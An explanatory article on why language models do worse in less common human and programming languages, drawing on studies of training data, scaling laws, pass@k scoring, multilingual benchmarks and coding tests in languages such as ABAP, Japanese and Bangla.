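# Why language models do worse in less common human and programming languages, and what follows for specialised coding tools

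## How language models learn languages, and how their code is scored

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Programmers use these models to write code by describing a task in ordinary words. The quality of the code depends on which programming language they ask for, and sometimes on which human language they ask in. The models have learned mostly from English text and from code in a few popular languages such as Python, JavaScript and Java, and their output tends to be worse in other languages.

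HumanEval, a collection of 164 short Python exercises that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) published in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, shows how much scores can differ between programming languages. By the end of 2025, a mid-sized open model could solve 91.5% of the exercises at the first attempt, on a version with extra tests (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Wallraven, Westenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation*, gave the same exercises to a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5, but asked for answers in ABAP, the language companies use to extend the business software of the German firm SAP. They added 16 database tasks and ran the whole set in August and September 2025. GPT-5 solved 19.3% on its first answer. About 85% of its failures, over all rounds of the experiment, occurred at the syntax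 check, before the code could be tested, so the main difficulty was writing valid ABAP rather than working out what the program should do.

The human language of the request can matter too, because the model has to turn the request into a program, and it has been trained on far more English than other languages. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence*, a survey by Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment on translating programs between programming languages. English prompts gave better translations, even with strong 2025 models and popular programming languages (C++, Java, Python and C#).

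### From raw text to a coding model

A model reads and writes tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. The same sentence can take more tokens in one human language than in another. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. All training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute those probabilities.

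In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Popular languages get their first and largest advantage here. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten of the 619 programming languages in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training, make up over 90% of the data. JavaScript accounts for 17%, Julia for 0.10% and Fortran for 0.07%.

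Developers then skew the data further towards common languages. Most keep their data secret, but the Olmo team published theirs. For the first training stage, of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, Ettinger and colleagues kept only English documents from their crawl of academic PDFs and used only the English and Simple English editions of Wikipedia. To set the proportions of programming languages, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and predicted which mixture would do best on their evaluation tasks. The chosen mixture gave more weight to Python and less to Java and Markdown, a text-formatting language. A shorter stage of 100 billion tokens included 10 billion tokens of code from various languages and another 10 billion of synthetic Python. A team that tunes its data to raise benchmark scores will favour whatever the benchmarks contain.

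How much does the volume of data matter? Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 420 models from scratch, 60 for each of seven programming languages, and fitted to each language the formula

L(N, D) = (N_c/N)^α_N + (D_c/D)^α_D + L_∞

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. The other symbols are fitted constants. As D grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so more code always helps, but by less and less, and the loss never falls below the floor L_∞. The constants differ between languages. Rust, which has strict rules and explicit types, needed less data to come near its floor than Python did, and Python had the highest floor of the seven languages. Scarcity is therefore not the only thing that makes a language hard. The finding is limited because all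 seven languages are popular enough to supply 64 billion tokens each. A low loss also does not guarantee a program that runs, since one wrong token can stop a program from compiling.

The same experiments measured transfer, which is improvement in one language that comes from training on another. A model trained on 64 billion tokens of Java and 64 billion of C#, a closely related language, predicted Java about a fifth better than a model trained on the same Java twice. Python gained almost nothing from adding another language and usually got slightly worse. These results are mildly encouraging for small languages, at least those that resemble a big one.

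After pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on pairs of a request and a good answer. For the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.3 million such pairs. About 669,000 of them concern coding, and about 70% of those come from a single set of Python algorithm problems. The dataset listed as multilingual supplies 4% of all the pairs. Answers can also be recordings of whole work sessions, including every edit and test result, instead of finished programs. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning on such recordings so that the model learns to try code, run it and correct it.

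Many developers, including the Olmo team, add a stage in which the model learns to prefer the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes its own answers, a program scores them (for code, mostly by running tests), and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the model writes four programs for one task and one of them passes. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25, so the passing program is 0.75 above average and each of the others is 0.25 below. Training adjusts the model's weights according to these differences. If all four programs fail, they all score the average and the model learns nothing from that task. The model therefore learns very little from this method in a language where it hardly ever writes a working program. However, Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, who sampled 32 programs per task, found that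 a starting success rate of 0.09% was enough for learning to begin.

They also argue that the gap between languages comes from both the amount of code in pretraining and everything after it. Later training needs good example answers and test environments that can run the code. These take expert labour, and few people have the expertise in a small language. If they are right, adding more code in rare languages to the pretraining data won't close the gap by itself. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues call the benefit of adding it small, citing a 2023 experiment by Orlanski and colleagues. A survey of the field reports that the same experiment improved performance by 66% in low-resource languages and reduced it by 13% in popular ones. Both accounts can be right, because a very low score is still low after a 66% improvement.

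### Low-resource, no-resource, dialect

A low-resource language is a human or programming language with little public text or code for a model to learn from. A no-resource language is a programming language so new or so closed that training data contain almost none of it. A dialect is one of several variants of a programming language that share most of their syntax but differ in details, such as the versions of the query language SQL that different database systems accept. A common problem with dialects is interference, which means errors in one language that come from habits learned in another. Interference can also occur between separate languages. For example, Python's list is called an Array in the new language MoonBit, which also has a FixedArray.

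"Low-resource" is a relative term, and researchers choose their own cutoffs. *A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation ...* (Joel, Wu and Fard, 2024, revised 2025) covers 111 papers and counts Rust and R as low-resource, though it quotes a figure of 3.5 million Rust developers. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues set the limit at 0.5% of public code but include Lua, which makes up 0.53%.

Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, counted public GitHub repositories in July 2025. Python had 21.5 million and Java 18.7 million. Among the languages they class as low-resource, R had 981,000 and Racket 22,200, a 44-fold difference. Their two no-resource languages, Gleam and MoonBit, had 2,900 and 400. Most of those repositories were recent. Gleam had only 560 and MoonBit seven before March 2024, the latest known training-data cutoff among the models they studied.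 Whether a language is "no-resource" therefore depends on the model, since a newer model may have been trained on a good deal of code that was missing from an older one's training data.

Labelling a language low-resource does not determine how well models score in it. On the hardest of three sets of exercises, four models from 2024 and 2025 solved between 59% and 89% of the tasks in Python and Java, and between 27% and 84% in the low-resource languages. These ranges overlap widely. In Gleam and MoonBit, the same models solved 0 to 1% of the tasks.

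### What the remedies change

In-context learning adds example programs or documentation to the prompt without changing the model's weights. The user sometimes supplies this material as a skill file, a short written guide that the software loads for a certain kind of task. Retrieval uses an automatic search to find relevant documentation or code and add it to the prompt. Continued pretraining changes the weights by giving a finished model more next-token training on raw code in the language. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, but it trains the model on requests paired with good answers. Constrained decoding leaves the prompt and weights unchanged and, during generation, blocks every next token that would break the language's grammar. A coding agent runs the model in a loop where it can edit files, run programs and read the results.

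Fine-tuning was the most common of these in the papers that Joel and colleagues collected. But their main search ended in May 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, so fine-tuning's popularity in those papers is weak evidence of what works best now.

### Unit tests and pass@k

Researchers usually score generated code by running it against unit tests, small checks that compare the program's result with the correct one. In a typical exercise, which Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues reproduce, the model must write a function that identifies non-prime numbers. The correct answers in two of the tests are "false" for 2 and "true" for 10. Tests only sample a program's behaviour, so a function that just checks whether the number is greater than 2 would pass both of these but give the wrong answer for 3. Tests are still a better guide than the older method of measuring how closely a program's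 text resembles a reference solution, because two correct programs can look quite different.

To test a model in a less common programming language, someone first has to translate the exercises and tests, and errors in the translation can be mistaken for the model's. Giagnorio and colleagues had ChatGPT draft the tests for Gleam and MoonBit, and had to make major repairs because ChatGPT could not write those languages well either.

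The same model can write a correct program on one occasion and a faulty one on the next. The usual measure, pass@k, is the estimated chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all tests. To estimate it for one task, Chen and colleagues generate n programs, with n at least as large as k, count the number c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all fail. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random choice of k programs contains no successes. If n = 10 and c = 2, the fraction for k = 1 is 8/10, so pass@1 is 20%. For k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible choices contain only failures, or about 22%, so pass@5 is about 78%. For k = 10, the choice must include both successful programs, so pass@10 is 100%.

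Chen and colleagues' formula avoids a bias in the simpler calculation, which would take a 20% success rate and put the chance of at least one success in five attempts at 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. They show that the simpler calculation gives too low a figure on average, because the 20% is itself only an estimate from a few samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the formula can produce pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100 from one batch of 200 programs. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that one team used 200 samples for open models but 20 for models behind a paid interface, which makes the scores of the latter coarser.

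A benchmark score is the average over all tasks, so it doesn't show how a model's successes are spread across them. Suppose two models each write ten programs for each of two exercises. One model always solves the first exercise and never the second, while the other solves each exercise five times out of ten. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at pass@5 the first model still has 50% and the second has 99.6%. Pass@1 and pass@5 scores therefore can't be converted into each other without the results for each task.

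Pass@1, pass@10 and agent scores measure different things. Pass@1 estimates how often a single generated answer is right, with no chance to run or repair it. Pass@10 counts a task as solved if any of ten answers passes the hidden tests. A programmer without such tests would have to find a correct one among the ten. An agent also makes several attempts, but it uses the error messages from each attempt in the next, and its score depends on which tools it has and how long it is allowed to keep trying.

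In the ABAP experiment, Wallraven and colleagues sent each failed program back with the error message, up to five times, and GPT-5's success rate rose from 19.3% to 77.1%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was ahead of GPT-5 on the first answer, with 24.1%, but finished behind it. Part of such a rise may come from having six attempts. If every task had offered the same 19.3% chance, six independent attempts without any feedback would have solved 72%. The tasks varied widely in difficulty, so the real figure would be lower, though still above 19.3%. The effect of feedback itself is clearer in a weaker model, Llama 3.3 70B, which produced no correct program in 1,800 first answers but reached 20.8% after five rounds. The messages it received included results from the same unit tests that decided its score, which someone starting with only a description of the task would not have.

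## English compared with other human languages

Developers usually compare human languages using translations of MMLU, a large set of English multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. The newest models do almost as well in most of these languages as in English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, an undated documentation page covering the Claude models of late 2026, lists results on Global-MMLU, a version in 42 languages, as percentages of each model's English score. Spanish is a high-resource language and Yoruba, spoken mainly in Nigeria, is a low-resource one. Bengali lies between them.

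| Language | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Bengali | 99.2% | 98.6% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 96.3% | 93.6% | 87.0% |

Relative figures make the difference look smaller than it would seem to a user. Suppose Haiku 5.5, the cheapest of the four, answers 90% of the English questions correctly. Its Yoruba score would be about 78%, so its errors would more than double, from 10 to about 22 in every hundred. On the same assumption, Fable 5.2 would go from 10 errors to about 11. Anthropic ran every model at its highest effort setting, so users may see a wider gap at lower settings.

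In 2024, some language models did far worse in some African languages than in English. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports tests that the company and its collaborators ran in five African languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the comparison, scored 80.3% in English, 62.1% in Swahili, 27.3% in Yoruba and 6.1% in Amharic. The newer GPT-4o mini scored 93.9% in English but only 42.7% in Amharic.

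It is hard to tell how much of the improvement since then is recent. In an October 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, models' Yoruba scores ranged from 46.1% to 78.9% of their English scores. In a June 2026 copy, the best Yoruba figure is 80.3%, which is lower than Haiku 5.5's on the current page. But the older figures come from a different test, a professional translation of MMLU into 14 languages, so part of the jump may reflect different questions or translations.

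Many developers publish only an average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports 94.0% over the 42 languages of Global-MMLU. Google DeepMind reports 88.4% for the largest of its open Gemma 4 models and 67.4% for the smallest on another multilingual version of MMLU. An average can hide one very weak language. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, on 257 science and technology questions from a shorter edition of *MMLU-ProX* (2025), a test with the same questions in each of 29 languages. The model averaged 72.7% over ten languages but scored 53.6% in Swahili, compared with 77.0% in English, 76.5% in Spanish and 74.6% in Bengali.

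### How much of the gap comes from the tests

Some differences in published scores come from errors in the tests. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of them in English, 95.2% in Swahili and only 80.0% in French, which is strange given how much French text is online.

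Part of the gap came from the scoring program, which parsed numbers in English format and so read the French "2.000" (two thousand) as two. Fixing this raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points. Some translations had also changed the problem. In one problem, a shop discounts every second glass, but in the German version it discounts every additional glass. Correcting the questions added another 8.4 points in French. After both fixes, the gap with English had fallen from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three problems. The scoring program also failed to recognise Bengali numerals. When Peter and colleagues fixed that, the Bengali score of Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 45.2% to 86.4%.

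After all the corrections, the strongest models had almost no gap left between English and other languages on this test, but weaker models still had one. OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 20B solved 99.6% of the problems in English and 81.2% in Swahili.

The corrections may make the gap look slightly too small. Peter and colleagues searched for errors among questions that most of the strong models had failed. They had Google's Gemini retranslate these questions, and repeated the process until models could solve them. This search would miss a mistranslation that made a problem easier, and retranslation might replace a correct but difficult sentence with a simpler one, though the team checked that the new versions kept all the relevant facts. A larger limitation is that the problems are too easy for the best models, so a gap on harder material would not show.

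Culturally specific questions can distort the comparison in either direction. A question about American law tests knowledge that Yoruba texts seldom contain, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model's Yoruba is poor. A translated American exam also leaves out most of what a Nigerian exam would cover, so a model can score well without knowing local subjects. MILU tests culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten languages of India. Anthropic reports an average of 93.0% for Fable 5.1, close to its 94.0% on Global-MMLU. The comparison is loose because the questions and languages differ, but the model clearly knows a good deal about Indian subjects. Multiple-choice tests also don't measure how well a model writes, and Anthropic warns in the same document that output quality varies by language.

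### Training data and shared capacity

The most obvious cause of the remaining gap is a shortage of text. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion weights. They used a web collection built to cover many languages, yet its text in languages such as Hindi and Swahili amounts to less than 0.3% of its English text. When they trained models on one language at a time, extra data and extra weights brought similar gains in all six languages they compared, including Swahili. Swahili is therefore not unusually hard to learn from, but its text runs out much sooner.

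A developer can train on the same text again, but each repetition adds less. Longpre and colleagues describe this with a formula for the amount of fresh text that repeated text is worth. If a language has U unique tokens and the model trains on a larger number D, the effective amount is

S(D; U) = U · [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

The fitted constant λ sets how fast the value of repetition fades. As D grows, the exponential term approaches zero, so the effective amount can never exceed U · (1 + 1/λ). With a λ of 0.5, for example, the effective amount would never exceed three times the unique text, however often that text was repeated.

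Most models also have to handle all their languages with a single set of weights. In 2019 Conneau and colleagues described what researchers now call the curse of multilinguality, in which adding languages to the training data makes a model worse at each of them because its capacity is limited. Longpre and colleagues measured the effect and fitted this formula for the loss in one language:

L(K, N, D_t) = L_∞ + A · K^φ / N^α + B · K^ψ / D_t^β

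K is the number of languages, N the number of weights and D_t the number of training tokens in that language. The other symbols are fitted constants, and the important ones are φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. If a developer quadruples the number of languages, the middle term grows by about 16% (a factor of 4^0.11), because more languages share the same weights. The last term shrinks by about 5%, because training on one language also improves the model's performance in others.

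To add those languages without making the model worse in the old ones, the developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much training text in total, which takes about 3.8 times the computing power. Each language then needs 32% less text of its own than before, so the curse is mild, at least for a developer who can afford a larger model. However, the formula assumes equal amounts of text in every language, and real training data are far from equal. For example, only 8% of the tokens for Meta's Llama 3 were not English.

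How much one language helps a model learn another depends partly on how similar they are, as with Java and C# among programming languages. Longpre and colleagues compared models trained half on one language and half on another with models trained on a single language. A score of zero means that both models needed the same amount of text in the target language, and a negative score means that the bilingual model needed more. Pairs with a common writing system averaged −0.23 and other pairs −0.39, so on average a second language hindered learning, but less when it shared the target language's script. Close relatives such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another. English was among the five most useful partners for 19 of 30 languages. The team measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the others from these.

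Developers building a model for one small language will usually do better to start from an existing multilingual model than to train from scratch. In the experiments with 2-billion-weight models, training from scratch gave better results only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, and few small languages have that much text.

### Tokenisers, price and context

A tokeniser is the program that cuts text into tokens. Its vocabulary consists of character sequences that were frequent in a large sample of text. If most of the sample is English, a common English word is usually a single token, while a word in a rarer language breaks into several. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) translated about 500,000 English training examples into five languages. They had to discard every example longer than 32,768 tokens,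 and they lost more of the Swahili ones, partly because Swahili takes more tokens.

Users also pay for these extra tokens. Suppose a provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. In English, a 1,000-token request costs 0.2 cents and a 500-token answer costs 0.5 cents, for a total of 0.7 cents. In a language that needs three times as many tokens, the same exchange costs 2.1 cents.

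The amount of text that fits in the context window, which is what a model can take into account at once, falls in the same proportion. A window of 200,000 tokens holds 200 English documents of 1,000 tokens each, but only 66 of the same documents in the other language.

The percentage difference in price is smaller if the model first reasons at length in English. For example, 4,000 tokens of English reasoning, charged as output, add 4 cents to each exchange, bringing the totals to 4.7 and 6.1 cents, a difference of 30% instead of 200%. Similarly, programmers who paste in a lot of source code pay the surcharge only on the prose around it.

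### English inside the model

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the one before. Researchers can translate the numbers from a middle layer back into words to get a rough idea of what the model is computing there. Lasbordes and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Wendler and colleagues did this with Llama 2 and found that the model passed through intermediate states close to English on its way to an answer in another language. Schut and colleagues supported this finding in 2025 with a different method. They altered the internal states, observed how the output changed, and found that changes derived from English text transferred better than changes derived from the other language itself.

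Lasbordes and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the effects of training. They fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3-8B, a base model with 8 billion weights, to reason in English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili, then compared how the weights had changed. In layers 13 to 22, the six sets of changes pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.6, where 1 means the same direction. The changes were much less similar in layers near the start and end of the model. This suggests that the middle layers do work common to all the languages, while the outer layers handle the particular language.

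They tested the idea by copying layers 13 to 22 from the English model into the French one, with no further training. The French model's average over five benchmarks rose from 72.4% to 74.7%, and it still reasoned in French. The Swahili model improved from 67.0% to 69.1%. Copying the French model's middle layers from the German or Chinese model instead produced no gain. So English training had produced better middle layers than training in the other languages. The middle layers may represent ideas in a form that belongs to no particular language, and training in English may have improved them most because the base model had seen so much of it, so the result doesn't show that the model thinks in English.

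Developers add to the imbalance after pretraining. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) notes that models learn to reason mainly from English examples and must then transfer the skill to other languages. How much this matters depends on the language. The copy of Qwen3-8B that Lasbordes and colleagues fine-tuned only in English averaged 74.3% on French versions of the benchmarks, slightly better than the copy that had learned to reason in French. On the Swahili versions, the English-only copy averaged 38.0%.

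Fine-tuning on Swahili questions and answers raised the Swahili average to 67.0% when the model reasoned in Swahili, and to 70.5% when it reasoned in English. Most of the gain therefore came from training on the questions and answers, and none of it required reasoning in Swahili.

### Misreading the question or reasoning badly

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, usually in English whatever the language of the question. If a model gets a Swahili problem wrong, it may have misread the Swahili or made a mistake in its reasoning. To separate the two, Kang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on the easiest problems of PolyMath, a multilingual mathematics test. It scored 96.5% in English and 29.3% in Swahili. When they started the model's reasoning with a correct English translation of the Swahili problem, its score rose to 88.0%. In Telugu, a language of southern India,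 the same change raised its score from 69.9% to 87.7%.

Kang and colleagues divided the 67-point gap between Swahili and English into failures of understanding, reasoning and writing the final response. To do this, they also took answers from the model's reasoning, in case it had found the right one and then garbled it in its final response. This alone raised the Swahili score to 31.7%, and adding the translation raised it to 90.1%. The translation added 58.4 points when answers came from the reasoning and 58.7 when they came from the final response. They attribute the average of the two, 87% of the gap, to failures of understanding. By the same method, they attribute about 2 points to writing the final response, and the remaining 6 or so to reasoning.

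The calculation somewhat favours understanding, since it attributes to reasoning only the part of the gap that understanding doesn't explain. An English version of the problem may also make the later steps easier, and the method counts that benefit as better understanding. But a second result from Kang and colleagues also supports the role of understanding. Across ten languages and five models, reasoning scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the models' ability to translate into English. In high-resource languages, the gap was much smaller and misunderstanding explained less of it.

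Lasbordes and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different method. They tested each of their models on the same benchmarks in English while it still reasoned in its own language. Separately, they trained models on the same questions and answers but with English reasoning. The table shows the gain from each change in percentage points.

| Language | English questions | English reasoning |
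|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| German | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| French | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Chinese | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Swahili | 5.5 | 3.5 |

The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the question in the three European languages, but less in Swahili and Chinese. The Swahili model did better on English questions even though its fine-tuning contained no English, so its weakness in reading Swahili probably comes from pretraining.

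Reasoning in a language other than English also lowered scores less than earlier work had suggested. On competition mathematics, the hardest of the benchmarks, Lasbordes and colleagues found a drop of 5 to 7 points in most languages and 12 in Swahili. A 2025 study by Barua and colleagues, which used far less training data in each language, had found an average drop of about 19 points. Lasbordes and colleagues consider their own figures an upper bound because they trained the models on machine translations. A small loss may be worth accepting, since people who don't read English can't check English reasoning.

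The reasoning needs checking because a model can reach a right answer through steps that don't support it. *Beg to Differ* (2025) reports that agreement between a model's steps and its answer fell twice as much in non-Latin scripts as in Latin ones, whether or not the answer was correct. For *PluraMath* (2026), human raters read models' solutions to mathematics problems and found them less coherent in underrepresented languages, where the models also kept to the requested language less consistently. The raters saw only 12 problems per difficulty level, and a 2,000-token limit cut off many solutions in every group of languages.

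Translating the question into English first improves results, as we would expect if misreading is the main problem. Kang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate every PolyMath problem into English, which raised Qwen3-4B's average over ten languages from 81.1% to 89.4%. They then trained a small detector to identify misunderstandings from the model's internal state. Translating only the 19% of problems that the detector flagged gave an average of 88.0%.

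*Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (Kang and Kim, 2026) trains a model to decide for itself whether to translate a problem. For each training problem, Kang and Kim sampled four solutions with a translation and four without, and counted translation as useful if it raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. In reinforcement learning, a correct answer without translation then earned a reward of 1. A correct answer with translation earned 1.1 if the translation was useful and 0.9 if it wasn't. Qwen3-4B scored 8.4 points higher with this method than a version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and no translator. Some of this gain comes from the translator, GPT-4.1, which is a far stronger model than Qwen3-4B. The trained model used the translator mostly for low-resource languages, including Yoruba and Zulu, which were not in its training examples.

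Kang and Kim also found that models that had misread a question often expressed doubt about its meaning in their reasoning but then gave a confident final answer. Someone who reads only the answer would not see that doubt.

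## Asking for code in a language other than English

A request for code can involve three languages. A programmer in Osaka might describe a task in Japanese, work in a project whose comments and variable names are partly Japanese, and want the answer in Python. Coding tests called "multilingual" often vary only the programming language and keep every request in English. A model given a Japanese request only has to read Japanese, because the program it should write is the same as for an English request. To add a Japanese comment, it also has to write Japanese.

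### Requests in English, Japanese and Chinese

In *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts* (2026), Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues gave models the same Python tasks in English, Japanese and Chinese. They took 756 problems from the programming contest site AtCoder, 100 from LeetCode, where people practise for job interviews, and 288 from BigCodeBench, whose tasks are closer to everyday programming. AtCoder publishes its problems in Japanese and English, LeetCode in English and Chinese, and BigCodeBench in English. The team machine-translated the missing versions from English, and native speakers corrected them.

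The seven models were GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, GitHub Copilot, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. Each model attempted every problem once per run, and its score is the median of five runs. All seven are well behind the leading models of late 2026. GPT-4o and Copilot were tested in mid-2024, and only DeepSeek-V3.2 was tested in 2026.

The table shows the median gap between a model's best and worst language, in percentage points. It leaves out Copilot and counts DeepSeek-V3.2 as closed, as Tokumasu and colleagues do, although its weights are public.

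| Tasks | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| AtCoder | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| LeetCode | 15.6 | 6.3 |
| BigCodeBench | 11.5 | 3.6 |

The two large figures for closed models are shaky. LeetCode's easy group has only 16 problems, so one problem moves a score by 6 points. The BigCodeBench figure is the median of only three gaps, and one of the other two comes from very odd results. GPT-4o solved 57.3% of the tasks in Japanese, 28.8% in English and 20.1% in Chinese, while every other model did better in English than in Japanese. GPT-4o's programs were also longer for Japanese requests, at 38 lines, against 16 for English and 12 for Chinese. It probably gave incomplete or badly formatted answers in English and Chinese, which would have little to do with how well it reads those languages.

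Models sometimes did better in other languages than in English. On LeetCode, they did best in Chinese as often as in English. On AtCoder, o3-mini solved 63.5% of the hardest problems in Japanese and 50.3% in English, and Copilot solved 47.6% of the easiest problems in Japanese and 30.7% in English. Models generally did best in the languages a site officially supports. Tokumasu and colleagues suggest that this is because more solutions, blog posts and discussions exist in those languages, and the models may have trained on them. If so, part of the advantage comes from having trained on the same problems. The unofficial versions are also translations, which may be harder to follow than the originals even after correction.

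The team repeated the AtCoder test with answers in C++, and o3-mini's advantage in Japanese disappeared. It solved 72.5% of the hardest problems in English, 73.0% in Japanese and 73.5% in Chinese. If o3-mini had misread the English problems, it should have failed in C++ too, so the 13-point gap probably came from how it wrote its Python answers. Across all the models, English was best or joint best 13 times in C++, and Japanese and Chinese nine times each, although AtCoder doesn't support Chinese.

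For a harder test, the team translated the AtCoder problems into five languages that have far less text online. These are the results on the easiest problems.

| Language | DeepSeek-V3.2 | o3-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.7% | 94.7% | 92.6% | 67.2% |
| Japanese | 95.2% | 95.8% | 92.6% | 51.3% |
| Chinese | 94.2% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 59.3% |
| Bulgarian | 93.1% | 70.4% | 23.3% | 40.2% |
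| Norwegian | 85.2% | 67.2% | 34.9% | 42.3% |
| Finnish | 83.6% | 72.0% | 66.1% | 20.6% |
| Thai | 81.5% | 79.4% | 64.6% | 3.7% |
| Slovak | 81.0% | 70.4% | 77.2% | 45.5% |

The drop from English is much larger here than for Japanese or Chinese, but which languages are hard depends on the model. Bulgarian was GPT-4o's worst language at all four levels of difficulty and DeepSeek-V3.2's best of the five. Tokumasu and colleagues suggest that Bulgarian is hard because it breaks into more tokens, but that can't explain DeepSeek's results. No native speaker checked these translations, but DeepSeek solved nearly as many problems in Bulgarian as in English, so the Bulgarian text must have been mostly usable, and GPT-4o's 23.3% has some cause other than bad translation. A programmer who wants to use one of these languages would have to test the model they plan to use.

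### Translating the request into English

Translation into English helped a small model with mathematics problems that it had misread. Tokumasu and colleagues tried translating coding problems into English with DeepL, Google Translate and GPT-4o, without correcting the output. On LeetCode, the median gain was about 6 points for both open and closed models. On BigCodeBench, it was 2.4 points for the closed models and 0.2 for the open ones. On AtCoder, the open models gained 3.2 points but the closed ones lost 5.3. Translating AtCoder problems into Japanese, the site's other official language, made both groups do worse.

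Comparing the hardest problems in the original Japanese, GPT-4o's English translation, and the site's own English helps show where the AtCoder losses came from.

| Model | Japanese | Translated into English | Site's own English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| o3-mini | 63.5% | 51.3% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.0% | 30.7% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 4.8% | 12.7% | 11.1% |

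For every model except DeepSeek-V3.2, the translation worked about as well as the site's English. Qwen gained from it because Qwen is better in English, and o3-mini lost because its Python answers were better in Japanese. DeepSeek's 24-point drop is harder to explain, since the other models handled the same translations and DeepSeek itself solved 60.8% of these problems from an unchecked machine translation into Bulgarian. The loss for closed models depends heavily on this one result, so it doesn't show that translation generally harms strong models.

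Tokumasu and colleagues offer a different explanation, that AtCoder wraps its problems in long stories. They labelled a problem narrative if it had a concrete subject such as a named person, a goal stated in terms of the story, or sentences a solver doesn't need. Of 50 hard AtCoder problems, 37 were narrative, compared with 16 of 32 on LeetCode. The AtCoder statements were also longer, with a median of 12 sentences against five. After translation, closed models did a median of 6.9 points worse on AtCoder's narrative problems than on its plain ones. On LeetCode, they did 3.4 points better on the narrative problems.

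One of DeepSeek's failures shows how a story can mislead a model. Two people share a cake cut into 16 pieces and want to eat A and B pieces, but neither may take two adjacent pieces. The plan works if neither A nor B is more than 8. DeepSeek also applied the rule to the leftover pieces, so its program would reject a request for one piece each, which leaves 14. Two annotators examined 50 of DeepSeek's failures on narrative problems and attributed 20 of them to the story.

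This makes it plausible that stories cause some errors, but the evidence that they explain the effect of translation is weak. Only 13 of the AtCoder problems were plain, so a single problem changes the score on them by almost 8 points, and the difference ranged from −14.0 to +15.9 points depending on the translation tool and target language. The team also didn't rewrite the same problems without their stories, which would have separated the effect of the story from the effects of length and difficulty.

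### A coding model for Bangla

Bangla (Bengali) is the fifth most spoken language in the world, but little training data pairs Bangla requests with code. To address this gap, Raihan, Anastasopoulos and Zampieri (2025) built TigerCoder, the first family of coding models made for the language. They adapted models with 1 billion and 9 billion weights using a collection of programming instructions they had built in Bangla. The larger model started from TigerLLM, an existing Bangla model. They also created MBPP-Bangla, a Bangla version of a standard set of short Python exercises. They report an 11 to 18% improvement in pass@1 over earlier models.

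In the same year, a research workshop held a competition in writing Python from Bangla instructions. One task, reproduced in *Enhancing LLM Code Generation Capabilities through Test-Driven Development and Code Interpreter* (2025), was to write a function that finds the nth Bell number, a quantity from combinatorics. Several teams did well without a dedicated Bangla model. Agarwala, Islam and Ghosh (2025), in *Code_Gen at BLP-2025 Task 2*, reached 83.8% with GPT-5 by translating the instructions and adding test assertions, while the open models they tried scored lower. Dihan, Ahmed and Rahman (2025), in *BanglaForge*, reached 84.0% by combining retrieval, translation, code review by a second model, and repairs after running the code. They call their score pass@1, although the system could correct its program before submitting it.

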